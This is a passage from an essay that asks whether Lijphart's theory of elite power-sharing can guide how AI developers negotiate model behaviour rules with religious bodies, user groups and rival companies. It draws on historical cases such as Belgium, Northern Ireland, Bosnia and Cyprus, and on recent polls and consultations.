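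Another reply is to bring the more hardline parties into government. In Northern Ireland, the Democratic Unionist Party and Sinn Féin overtook the more moderate parties that had led the way to the 1998 agreement. Horowitz treats this as a failure. But the two parties formed a government together in 2007, and Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary argued in 2009 that voters had chosen each party as the strongest defender of its community while both parties were becoming more moderate. Later events give some support to both sides. The Democratic Unionists governed with Sinn Féin for long periods but walked out in 2022, when they were losing voters to an even more hardline party.

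Horowitz's problem of the majority is less serious for AI rules if no group of users has a majority. He also thinks leaders agree more readily when they can't foresee which group will gain. In Nigeria in 1978, after a civil war and years of military rule, nobody knew which group would be the next victim. The new constitution required a president to have support across two thirds of the states. Groups of AI users face some of the same uncertainty, because nobody knows what questions the next models will raise, and even a large group might want protection against answers it can't yet imagine. But every group can see what it would lose on familiar matters such as abortion.

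### Participants with no followers

Most people who take part in public-input exercises on AI rules speak only for themselves. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise and OpenAI's 2025 exercise could show what people think, but no community chose them to negotiate, and what they accept does not bind anyone else.

Suppose twelve Pentecostals in a sample of a thousand accept a compromise on how a model should discuss prayer and healing. Other Pentecostals have no reason to feel bound by it, and most will never hear of it. Magnago had to defend the package to his party, but nobody has to defend this compromise to other Pentecostals. The twelve are freer than he was, because they have no followers to lose to a rival. They can change their minds during a discussion without anyone calling them traitors. But because they have no followers, they can offer the other side only their own votes.

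A public vote could replace the missing step. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen people and a chair, recommended changing the constitution on abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and about two thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. The assembly's members did not have to persuade an organized following, because politicians and campaigners took the question to the whole country. Developers' exercises have had no comparable second stage. In a worldwide vote, large groups could again outvote small ones.

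Developers can also combine people's opinions themselves, without a bargain. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view (Fauria, 2026, *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*). Averaging doesn't require leaders, but someone has to choose the weights, and the people whose views are averaged have not agreed to give anything up. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a model should ever mock a prophet, may also have no midpoint.

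### Religious bodies as negotiators

Unlike survey participants, some religious bodies have members, officials and a recognized way to take a position. A developer that wanted to negotiate with one would therefore know whom to contact. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Gina Christian, 2026) reports that America's Catholic bishops have been meeting technology leaders and engaging lawmakers. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has put guidance on AI in its handbook, according to *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

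#### The Rome Call

The best-known agreement between religious leaders and technology companies is the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched it in February 2020, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in January 2023, and leaders of several other religions joined them in Hiroshima in July 2024. The signatories endorse six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

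Leaders of rival traditions signed the Rome Call, which is some evidence that they can work across their divisions. But it is weak evidence that they can compromise, because a Catholic, a Muslim and a Buddhist can all support reliable AI without giving up anything. The text contains no guidance on how a model should answer questions about abortion or leaving a religion. It is also voluntary, and no court or council can penalize a company that breaks its promise.

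#### The consultations of 2026

Developers have since asked religious thinkers about harder questions. On March 30 and 31, 2026, Anthropic invited fifteen Christian scholars to its headquarters to discuss how it trains Claude and the moral frameworks it writes into the model. One of them, Greg Cootsona, described the meeting in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. Participants could report what people said but not who said it or who was there, unless those people identified themselves. This rule lets people speak frankly, and the Dutch and Belgian leaders also negotiated in private. Unlike the scholars, though, those leaders produced a result that they then had to defend under their own names.

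Cootsona recounts another discussion in which people disagreed about what Claude should say to someone who might harm themselves out of despair. A Catholic suggested reminding the person that they are a child of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist thinker saw the problem as attachment and stressed that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to combine the two views, and Cootsona wondered how that could be done.

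Leaders with authority to bargain might have resolved the disagreement another way, by trading concessions. For example, the Catholic could accept that Claude won't mention God unless the user does first, and the Buddhist could accept the same limit on teaching about the soul. Each would then have to persuade their own community that the other side's concession justified their own. A scholar can propose this trade but can't commit a church to it, so the Anthropic team has to decide for itself how to reconcile what it hears.

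*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic asked scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups what makes an AI good and how good character forms. One session, with scholars of neuroscience and character, led Anthropic to test a tool that gave Claude a short reminder of its ethical commitments. In several internal tests, Claude misbehaved much less often when the tool was part of its decision process. The researchers had not yet worked out how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

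So the conversations can influence Claude, though we can learn little from this result about whose values the model should follow. Anthropic hopes the conversations "might inform" its constitution, training and tests, but has not promised to adopt any of the groups' recommendations. Business Report (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the firm was working to include more voices. That would make the advice more representative, but it would not give anyone the power to decide.

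The Faith-AI Covenant has a more ambitious aim. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and partner in the initiative, hopes it will eventually produce norms that companies follow. Its first roundtable, in New York in spring 2026, brought together Anthropic, OpenAI and groups including the Sikh Coalition, the Hindu Temple Society of North America and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America. But Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, warned that religious communities have different priorities, and The Philadelphia Inquirer found it unclear how far companies act on what faith leaders tell them.

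The third roundtable took place in Nairobi on October 13. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) lists the All Africa Conference of Churches and the Evangelical Alliance of Kenya among the participants. They discussed how to protect children and prevent radicalization, which are sensible places to start because most religious leaders can agree on them. They also discussed how to represent African languages and values, which is closer to the disputes that power-sharing is meant to settle.

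#### Could they deliver their followers?

Even a religious leader with a seat at a real negotiation might not be able to get followers to accept the result. Many Catholics ignore their bishops on contraception, and they could just as easily ignore an agreement their bishops made about chatbots. Leaders who compromise can also lose members to stricter rivals, as Horowitz would expect. Between 2019 and 2023, about a quarter of the United Methodist Church's American congregations left in a dispute over homosexuality. A church that officially approved a model's answers on that subject could face a similar dispute.

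Followers might object less to a deal on AI than to one on their church's own teaching, because most would never read the rules and could stop using the model. But that also makes their leader's agreement less useful to the other groups. The Dutch party leaders of 1917 could deliver votes in parliament, while a bishop who accepts a compromise on Claude's behavior can offer little more than public approval.

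Religions also differ in how much authority their leaders have. The Catholic Church has a pope, Sunni Islam has no single head, and people without a religion usually have nobody to speak for them on how AI should behave. Webb Keane, an anthropologist whom Fauria interviewed, warns that companies will favor some traditions and distort others if they treat religion as a store of moral principles to extract. Negotiations would also favor some religions over others, namely those with a clear hierarchy.

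### Could the heads of AI companies be the leaders?

On another reading, the leaders who matter are the heads of the AI companies. They are few enough to meet in one room, and they can change how their models behave. Several have warned publicly that AI could be catastrophic, so they seem to understand the danger that would give them a reason to cooperate.

Leaders of AI companies would find it hard to keep a bargain. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the Vatican in May 2026 that every leading AI company, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, including the pressure to stay commercially viable. A chief executive who accepted a strict common rule could lose customers to a company that refused it, much as a moderate party loses voters to a more hardline one. Investors might then force the executive out, as Brian Faulkner was forced to resign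 as Ulster Unionist leader in 1974 after his party voted against the Sunningdale deal he had negotiated.

#### The antitrust suit

American competition law adds an obstacle that the Dutch leaders never faced. Lijphart described power-sharing as government by "elite cartel", and antitrust law exists partly to prevent cartels. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

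The suit does not show that such statements are illegal. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. But executives who want an agreement still take a legal risk if they make explicit promises to one another, because those are easier to prove in court. They could reduce that risk by keeping the agreement vague, but it would then be harder to enforce.

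The antitrust risk also depends on what the companies agree to do. An agreement to slow development would keep better products from customers, which is close to the harm antitrust law is meant to prevent. A shared rule against helping with biological weapons would be easier to defend, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a common safety standard against any harm to competition. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that binds them all. So antitrust law discourages private bargains more than it discourages cooperation in general.

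A deal among company heads would not be power-sharing in Lijphart's sense. Users choose a chatbot because it is useful or cheap, and a devout Muslim and a militant atheist may both subscribe to ChatGPT, so Altman can't bargain for one against the other. If the companies all agreed on how to treat jokes about religion, users who disliked the rule might be worse off, because they could no longer switch to a competitor with a different one.

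### Is there a tradition of compromise to build on?

The last of Lijphart's nine conditions is a tradition of accommodation, and Belgium had a strong one. Its leaders began passing laws in the late nineteenth century to put Dutch on an equal footing with French. From 1950 they also gave the two language groups equal numbers of ministers, twenty years before the constitution required it.

South Tyrol had a much weaker tradition of compromise, and its success suggests that leaders can share power without much of one. The only precedent Schneckener finds is that German- and Italian-speaking parties had governed the province in coalition before the autonomy package of 1969. He also thinks that a failed attempt can help. Northern Ireland's joint government of 1974 lasted only five months, but it gave the negotiators of 1998 an example of Protestants and Catholics in office together.

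AI has the beginnings of two such traditions. Developers have cooperated on safety since 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares research and good practice. Religious leaders have been meeting one another for longer, and the Rome Call and the Faith-AI Covenant build on those meetings. But the companies have mostly dealt with dangers they all want to avoid, and the religious leaders with principles they already share. Neither group has reached a settlement like that of 1917, in which each side accepted something it had opposed for decades. Groups of AI users have no earlier settlement, successful or failed, to draw on.

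## Do AI users share a loyalty or a threat that would hold them together?

Nobody has shown that AI users share a loyalty strong enough to hold them together in a serious dispute. Many of them worry about AI, but they fear different things, and some of those fears put them in conflict with one another. Lijphart counts overarching loyalties and external threats among his seven less important conditions, so lacking them matters less than having a majority group or great inequality between groups.

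### How a loyalty or a threat could help

Suppose two groups disagree about a law, and a compromise would be worth 45 points to each. A group that holds out is equally likely to get everything it wants, worth 100 points, or to see the talks collapse, worth nothing. Holding out is worth 50 points on average, so neither group compromises.

A threat makes it worse for both groups if talks fail. If failure would leave the country open to an invasion that would take 40 points from each group, holding out is worth only 30, and both groups do better to compromise. A shared loyalty makes each group care about the other. If a group values every point the other side gets at 0.3 of a point of its own, the compromise is worth 58.5 to it, while holding out is still worth 50. The numbers are invented, but they show that a loyalty can produce a settlement without changing anyone's opinion of the law.

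Schneckener calls a loyalty overarching when most people on each side are attached to the same symbols, institutions or values, and no group thinks it owns the state. Northern Ireland lacked even a name both sides could use, because unionists had claimed "Ulster" for themselves.

A loyalty can also settle whether the groups should stay together. The philosopher Brian Barry, whom Butenschøn quotes, observed that groups divided by religion or class usually ask how to run their country, whereas ethnic groups may ask whether it should be one country. He thought the second question leaves little room for negotiation.

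### Does national feeling help Belgians to agree?

Belgium is the usual example of a divided country with a shared loyalty. Knappskog gives figures from a 1995 survey:

| | Flanders | Wallonia |
|---|---|---|
| Identified first with Belgium | 51.9% | 65.1% |
| Identified first with their own region | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Felt at least as Belgian as Flemish or Walloon | 73.3% | 88.0% |
| Felt only Flemish or only Walloon | 3.6% | 1.9% |

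Pappalardo wrote in 1981 that nationalism was much weaker in Belgium than in any other European country. The survey doesn't necessarily contradict him, because it asked which attachment came first, not how strong it was. Knappskog adds that Flemish and Walloon nationalism were weak too, so even a mild Belgian feeling could come first.

Pappalardo's main objection is that nobody has shown a direct causal link between national feeling and the settlement of conflicts. The 1995 figures can't establish this link, because the two language groups had by then formally shared power for 25 years, and people may have felt Belgian partly because the arrangement worked. South Tyrol's settlement succeeded without much shared regional feeling. German-speakers there called the region "Südtirol" to mark it as part of Tyrol, and the Italian government refused to use the word in official documents until the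 late 1960s. In 2000, Schneckener saw only early signs of an identity that both groups might share.

A shared symbol seems to have helped directly in at least one case. Andeweg recounts in *Consociationalism in the Low Countries* that King Albert I chaired the talks at Loppem in 1918 that brought Catholics, socialists and liberals into one government. All three respected the king, so he could invite them to talks more easily than any party leader could. Even so, some Belgians called the result the "Coup de Loppem". Pappalardo is right that the link is unproven, but the Belgian case suggests that a shared loyalty might help by giving rivals someone they all trust to bring them together.

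### Threats that unite and divide

The best evidence that danger can encourage cooperation comes from small European states. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein compared seven of them, including Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and the Netherlands, with five large states. Several of the small states had bitter domestic conflicts between the world wars, but after 1945 they became known for cooperation between business, unions and government. In *Small States and Small States Revisited* (2003), Katzenstein attributes this above all to a perception of vulnerability. A country's dependence on foreign trade mattered less than how exposed its people felt, and that feeling supported a belief in partnership between the classes.

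However, a sense of danger gave people a reason to work together without determining their goals, and partnership differed from country to country. Austria had a large nationalized industry and a more social form of cooperation, while Switzerland's private banks were typical of a more liberal form.

Pappalardo objects that a threat can also be counterproductive, and Belgium's experience in the First World War supports him. Having a common enemy helped to bring Catholics and socialists together, and the Pact of Loppem, which followed four years of German occupation, eased the conflict over voting rights. But the war also drove Dutch- and French-speakers apart. The language division became more political because the army sent Flemish soldiers to fight for a state that addressed them in French, which most of them did not understand. The Germans also courted the Flemish movement, and many French-speakers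 came to suspect it of sympathy with the occupier.

In the example of the two groups, the threat encourages agreement only if both expect to suffer. A group that expects the invader to treat it well loses nothing when the talks collapse, so it still prefers to hold out. Pappalardo's objection therefore refutes the simple claim that threats are favorable, but not Lijphart's narrower claim that a danger helps when every segment sees it as shared. Applying that claim to AI requires asking who expects to be harmed and who expects to gain.

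### Do AI users feel that they belong together?

Wolff and Cordell describe Lijphart's overarching loyalties as territorial. The only territory that all AI users share is the world, and surveys of attachment to the world give very different results depending on the question. In a 2016 poll by GlobeScan for the BBC World Service, 51 percent of people across 18 countries said they saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country. But when the same poll asked which identity mattered most, 52 percent chose their nationality and 17 percent chose world citizenship. The second question is closer to a hard bargain, where people would have to put one loyalty ahead of another.

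Identifying with the world as a whole may still affect what people do. Nancy Buchan and colleagues reported in 2011 on an experiment with people in six countries, including Iran, Russia and the United States. Participants could keep tokens, put them in a fund shared with people nearby, or put them in one that also benefited strangers abroad. Those who identified more with the world gave more to the worldwide fund, even after the researchers accounted for how much participants expected others to give. This partly answers Pappalardo, but the researchers measured identity and did not change it, so generous people may have been more likely to call themselves citizens of the world. Giving away a few tokens is also much easier than accepting a rule that offends one's religion.

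#### The protests over GPT-4o

Users of one product could also form a community, and the clearest test began on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people liked the older model for its warmth. Users protested on Reddit and under the hashtag #keep4o, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

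Huiqian Lai, who studied 1,482 posts from the protest, found that people relied on GPT-4o for their work and had become attached to it. Because OpenAI removed the model without giving them a choice, many began to speak of users' rights instead of a personal loss. The protest crossed borders, with many posts in Japanese as well as English. So users who had never met could quickly find a common cause and act on it.

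But the protesters shared an attachment to a model rather than to other users. Some ChatGPT users preferred GPT-5, and others mocked the protesters or thought their feelings unhealthy. The campaign also did not require anyone to give something up for people who disagreed with them, because OpenAI could offer the old model beside the new one. A better test of loyalty would be a rule that has to apply to everyone, such as one on whether ChatGPT may mock a prophet. Nothing in the protest suggests that its Christian, Muslim and atheist members would have accepted defeat on such a rule to stay together.

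AI users may need less shared loyalty than the citizens of a divided country, because most of them can switch to another chatbot when they dislike a rule. But this also gives them less reason to compromise than Belgians had, since Belgians had to live with one another or break up the country.

### Agreement without attachment

People in different countries agree on some general questions about AI. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries, 70 percent of respondents thought AI needed regulation. In a 2025 Ipsos poll across 30 countries, about four in five people wanted companies to disclose when their products use AI. OpenAI consulted people from various countries about its Model Spec that year. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI concentrated on the points where they did not.

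Agreement on a rule makes power-sharing less necessary, since people who already agree don't have to bargain, but it does not make them loyal to one another. A Brazilian and a German who both want companies to label AI-generated pictures may still refuse to give way to each other on abortion. People can also share a loyalty without agreeing, as many Flemings and Walloons did when they felt Belgian while disagreeing about language for decades.

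The agreement may also depend on how general the question is. Almost any government could claim to be regulating AI, but a Chinese censor, a French data-protection official and an American safety campaigner would write very different rules. A general question, like the everyday requests in Zhang and colleagues' survey, doesn't show whether people agree on the rules that would cause the most trouble.

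### Are people worried about the same thing?

Poll results conflict even on whether most of the world is worried about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. In most of them, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited about AI in daily life, according to a summary by the Russian news agency АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). Concern was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%). Excitement was more common than concern in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh.

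A Gallup survey published five days later also covered 37 countries but found the opposite balance, with more adults feeling positive than negative about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in Western countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future.

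The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries and reports medians of 42 percent for this answer, 34 percent for mainly concerned and 16 percent for mainly excited. Comparing only the worried with the excited therefore leaves out the most common answer in many countries. The wording matters less in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with different questions, and in each, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one.

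People can also be both nervous and hopeful about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that nervousness about AI products rose by two points to 52 percent in the 2025 Ipsos survey, while optimism also grew. These mixed feelings make AI less likely to unite people than an invading army, which most people would see only as a threat.

#### Differences between and within countries

In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 19 percent of Indians and 16 percent of South Koreans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Greeks differed even more by age, with 59 percent of those aged 50 and over mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. In Britain, 47 percent of women and 32 percent of men were mainly concerned.

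Some of these gaps may be closing. The Russian summary of Pew's 2026 results attributes the recent growth in concern to younger people, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. If that continues, worry about AI could become more common across generations, but old and young might still worry about different things.

#### Jobs, inequality and loss of control

In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe another survey, conducted in 2026 by the research firm Public First, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The most common fears included losing jobs, losing human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors.

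Fear for jobs is widespread but does not have the same effect everywhere. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76 percent of both Australians and South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. Yet Australians were the most concerned about AI, while South Koreans were among the few who were more often excited than concerned. Among Nigerians, 27 percent expected more jobs and 26 percent expected fewer. In Public First's poll, Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society. Brazilians were also among the most positive, although about half of them told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI in daily life.

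The most widely shared expectation is that AI will increase inequality. In all 37 countries, more people told Pew that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than that it would narrow it. But people who expect this don't necessarily have the same interests. An employer who replaces clerks with an AI model gains from the change the clerks fear, so the two are likely to want different rules. As with the German occupation of Belgium, some people expect to do much better out of job losses and inequality than others.

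Loss of control over AI is closer to a danger everyone shares. Dutch farmers have cooperated through water boards since the fourteenth century to build and maintain dikes. A flood would have ruined Catholic and Protestant farms alike, and no farmer could keep the water out without help from neighbors. If people came to believe that an uncontrollable AI could harm everyone, they would have a similar reason to cooperate.

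Even if AI users shared a fear of losing control over AI, it would mainly give them a reason to agree on safety measures, such as tests for dangerous abilities and rules against helping with weapons. Dutch water boards could likewise maintain dikes without deciding which church was right. The shared fear would help with religious and political disputes over AI only if people carried the habit of compromise from safety to those disputes, and the Dutch took centuries to develop that habit.

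### Rivalry between the United States and China

If people see a foreign country's AI as the danger, that fear may unite people within each country but divide countries from each other. An American who fears Chinese control of AI has a reason to want American companies to move faster, while someone who fears that no company can control its models has a reason to want all of them to slow down. Both may tell a pollster that they are very worried about AI, and they would be counted together.

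The rivalry also makes it harder to find a rule-maker everyone trusts. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53 percent of people in 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. More people trusted their own country than trusted either power. A person who trusts neither power has little reason to side with one against the other, and may prefer national rules to any worldwide settlement.

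Rivals can still agree that they share some dangers. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of serious harm from the most capable AI models. A year later, their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements concern disasters that neither government wants, so they are not evidence that the two could agree on what a chatbot should say about Taiwan.

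### What if people fear the developer?

The threats Lijphart described usually came from outside the groups that had to reach a settlement. With AI, users may instead fear the company that writes the rules. They could unite against it, as colonized peoples have united against an empire, but they would still have to agree on what should replace the company's rules.

A shared enemy did not keep the Low Countries united in the 1570s, long before their modern power-sharing. In 1576 their seventeen provinces agreed in the Pacification of Ghent to respect their religious differences and jointly resist Spanish Habsburg rule. But they did not settle how Catholics and Calvinists would live together. By 1579 several Catholic provinces in the south had made their own peace with the Spanish king, and provinces in the north, where Calvinists were stronger, had formed a separate union.

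A developer could divide its critics in the same way. Suppose religious users and artists campaign together against a developer, the religious users because its model's output mocks their faith and the artists because it trained the model on their work without permission. If the developer stops the mockery, the religious users may leave the campaign, which would weaken the artists' position. The developer need not be acting in bad faith, since handling complaints one at a time is ordinary business practice.

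Two recent lawsuits show how differently people can see the same AI companies, four of which are defendants in both. In the antitrust suit of September 2026, chatbot subscribers objected to AI leaders' public support for slowing development. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

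The November suit illustrates the fear, but it is poor evidence that AI users are united, because a few organizations can sue without consulting the billion people who use AI. The plaintiffs are also asking the court to stop the companies from building more advanced models, so they don't need to agree on how a model should behave.

Distrust of developers might still help users agree on procedure. People who disagree about abortion could all demand that a company publish its rules, give notice before changing them and explain how it handled objections. The protesters of 2025 would have had good reason to demand notice, and so would a school that had built its lessons around one model. Such a coalition could ask for a fairer way to make the rules even if its members disagreed about what the rules should say.

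## Can groups share power when the developer has the last word?

Lijphart's theory is about groups that hold power together. With AI, the developer holds the power. It may lend some to the groups, but it can take that power back for any model it runs. This doesn't make power-sharing impossible, since groups in Northern Ireland, Cyprus and Bosnia also tried it under a higher authority. But a developer can overrule users on almost everything and has commercial interests in the outcome. The users' main advantage is that they can leave a product much more easily than people can leave a country.

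The developer's final authority also changes why some of the conditions help. When no group forms a majority, every group normally has a reason to bargain, but here even a small group can win alone if it persuades the company.

In the earlier example, two groups each value a compromise at 45 points and complete victory at 100. If the developer decides whenever they disagree, and is equally likely to side with either, then lobbying it is worth an average of 50 points to each group, and neither will compromise. If the developer would instead impose a rule that each group values at only 20 points, both do better by compromising. So a final authority can encourage or discourage agreement, depending on what the groups expect it to do if they fail to agree.

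### Three countries with a higher authority

#### Northern Ireland

In December 1999, Protestant and Catholic parties in Northern Ireland formed a joint government that included Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The 1998 agreement had been vague about when the IRA would disarm, and David Trimble, the Protestant first minister, was about to resign because the IRA had not started. In February 2000, after ten weeks, the British minister for Northern Ireland suspended the joint government. Schneckener explains that the British minister did this to prevent Trimble's resignation. To return to office, Trimble would have needed a majority of the Protestant side in the assembly, and he might not have got it. The IRA then gave new guarantees, and the joint government resumed in May.

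Britain may have saved power-sharing in Northern Ireland by temporarily suspending it. But it did so under a law that the British Parliament had passed within days and that no party in Northern Ireland could veto. Brendan O'Leary, a political scientist who generally supports Lijphart's approach, argued that the suspension broke the 1998 agreement.

Parliament went further in 2019, when Northern Ireland had been without a joint government for more than two years. It voted to decriminalize abortion and legalize same-sex marriage there unless the parties restored their government by October 21. They missed the deadline, and both changes went ahead although the Democratic Unionists, then the largest party, opposed them. Under Lijphart's model, a segment would expect a veto on questions like these.

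#### Cyprus and Bosnia

Three outside powers, Britain, Greece and Turkey, agreed on the framework for an independent Cyprus at conferences in Zurich and London in 1959. Schneckener notes that the Greek and Turkish Cypriots had only a partial and indirect role in the negotiations. A treaty let the three powers intervene if anyone violated the constitution's basic principles, but they failed to save power-sharing when it broke down in 1963. In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup against President Makarios. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded five days later, and it later occupied more than a third of the island.

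In Bosnia, the governments overseeing the peace agreement decided in December 1997 that their High Representative could impose laws and dismiss officials. Within months he chose a national flag because parliament could not agree on one. He also introduced license plates that used only letters shared by the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so a car's plates no longer showed which side its driver came from. The new plates made it safer to cross the old front lines, and Bosnia's own leaders might never have agreed to them.

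The same powers let a later High Representative dismiss about 60 Bosnian Serb officials on a single day in 2004. A year earlier, Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin had compared the office to British rule in India and argued that it was holding back democratic politics in Bosnia. Politicians who expect an outsider to make the unpopular decisions can refuse every compromise, and the country will still be governed.

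#### Courts as a narrower authority

South Tyrol has a higher authority with a much smaller role. If its parliament passes a law that two thirds of one language group's members oppose, that group can challenge it in Italy's Constitutional Court. Schneckener treats this kind of arbitration as a fifth element of power-sharing, alongside Lijphart's four devices. A court can strike down a law, but the groups still have to agree on what should replace it, so they keep a reason to bargain that Bosnia's leaders partly lost.

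### Guarantor or controller?

Lijphart's list of favorable conditions includes outsiders only as a threat. Michael Kerr, who compared Northern Ireland and Lebanon, thinks helpful outside pressure is itself a condition for power-sharing, because it gives leaders a reason to accept an agreement and keep supporting it. O'Leary and John McGarry also think Lijphart paid too little attention to outsiders who help.

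The restoration of Northern Ireland's joint government in 2007 fits this view. The year before, the British and Irish governments had given the parties a deadline and warned that, if they missed it, the two governments would cooperate more closely in running the province. The Democratic Unionists did not want the Irish government to have a larger role, and in May 2007 they took office with Sinn Féin. The warning was in effect like a threat to impose the 20-point rule.

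Lustick's idea of control suggests a less friendly reading. In his 1979 account, the state acts as an umpire when groups rule jointly, but under control the dominant group uses it to manage the others. A developer could play either role. It might consult users to find terms they can all accept, or to learn how much they will tolerate and then do as it likes within those limits. An outsider who saw only the consultation could not easily tell which it was doing.

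Lijphart calls control a "majoritarian dictatorship" and, citing Northern Ireland and Sri Lanka, doubts that it lasts. The charge of dictatorship applies even more strongly to a developer, which doesn't have a majority of users behind it. His doubt that control lasts is less convincing for AI. Control broke down in those countries because the groups it excluded fought back, whereas people who dislike a chatbot's answers are more likely to stop using it, so a developer could keep control for a long time.

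Groups can also share offices in a country that is not a democracy. Lijphart notes that scholars have applied his theory to Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. After President Tito died in 1980, Yugoslavia had a collective presidency whose members, one from each republic and province, took turns leading it. The Communist Party remained the only legal party and had authority over them all. The party broke apart in January 1990, and war began the following year. Yugoslavia is evidence that people can share power under an authority they did not elect, but also that they may be unable to continue without it.

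### Three tests for a final authority

The cases suggest that three things matter about a final authority. The first is whether it can overrule the groups, because that determines how much they have left to bargain over. The second is whether it has interests of its own, since Greek and Turkish Cypriots could hardly trust each other's patron to be fair. The third is whether groups can refuse its decisions or leave, which gives them some protection even if the authority can overrule them and has its own interests.

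| Authority | Can it overrule the groups? | Does it have interests of its own? | Can the groups refuse or leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in Northern Ireland | Yes, through an act of Parliament | Some, though it declared in 1990 that it had no "selfish strategic or economic interest" there | A majority can vote to join Ireland, and either side can bring down the joint government |
| Guarantor powers in Cyprus | Only to uphold the constitution | Strong: Greece and Turkey each backed one side, and Britain kept military bases | No: the treaties ruled out both partition and union with another country |
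| High Representative in Bosnia | Yes, by decree since 1997 | Few, though the office answers to foreign governments | No |

Northern Ireland has the best record of the three cases, and it is the only one where a powerful authority had a limited interest in the outcome and gave people a way to leave. Three cases are too few to show that these conditions explain the better record, but they are a reason to ask whether a developer's interest in the outcome is limited and whether people can leave.

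### Can a developer overrule its users?

OpenAI states that it makes the rules for its models. It published its latest Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company writes the document, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Businesses that build on the models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

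OpenAI removed much of the Model Spec's detailed style guidance and organized the rest around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. This change could matter to a group that wants to negotiate over the text, because the more a developer relies on a model's judgment, the less the group gains by winning an argument over a sentence. The group would also need a say in how the developer trains and tests that judgment.

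OpenAI's staff decide what goes into the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from many departments approve the final version. They often reach consensus, especially once they have written down the trade-offs precisely. This resembles the bargaining Lijphart describes, except that the parties are departments such as research, policy and legal.

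Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, gives Anthropic's official decision-making the final say when the parties that instruct Claude disagree about safety. Anthropic bases this on current laws and norms, which it says make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on any special wisdom. It also wants Claude to act in ways that people of many traditions could accept, but those people have no vote on whether Claude does so. Claude may refuse to help Anthropic with something seriously unethical, but no group of users has a comparable right to refuse a rule.

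### Does the developer have interests of its own?

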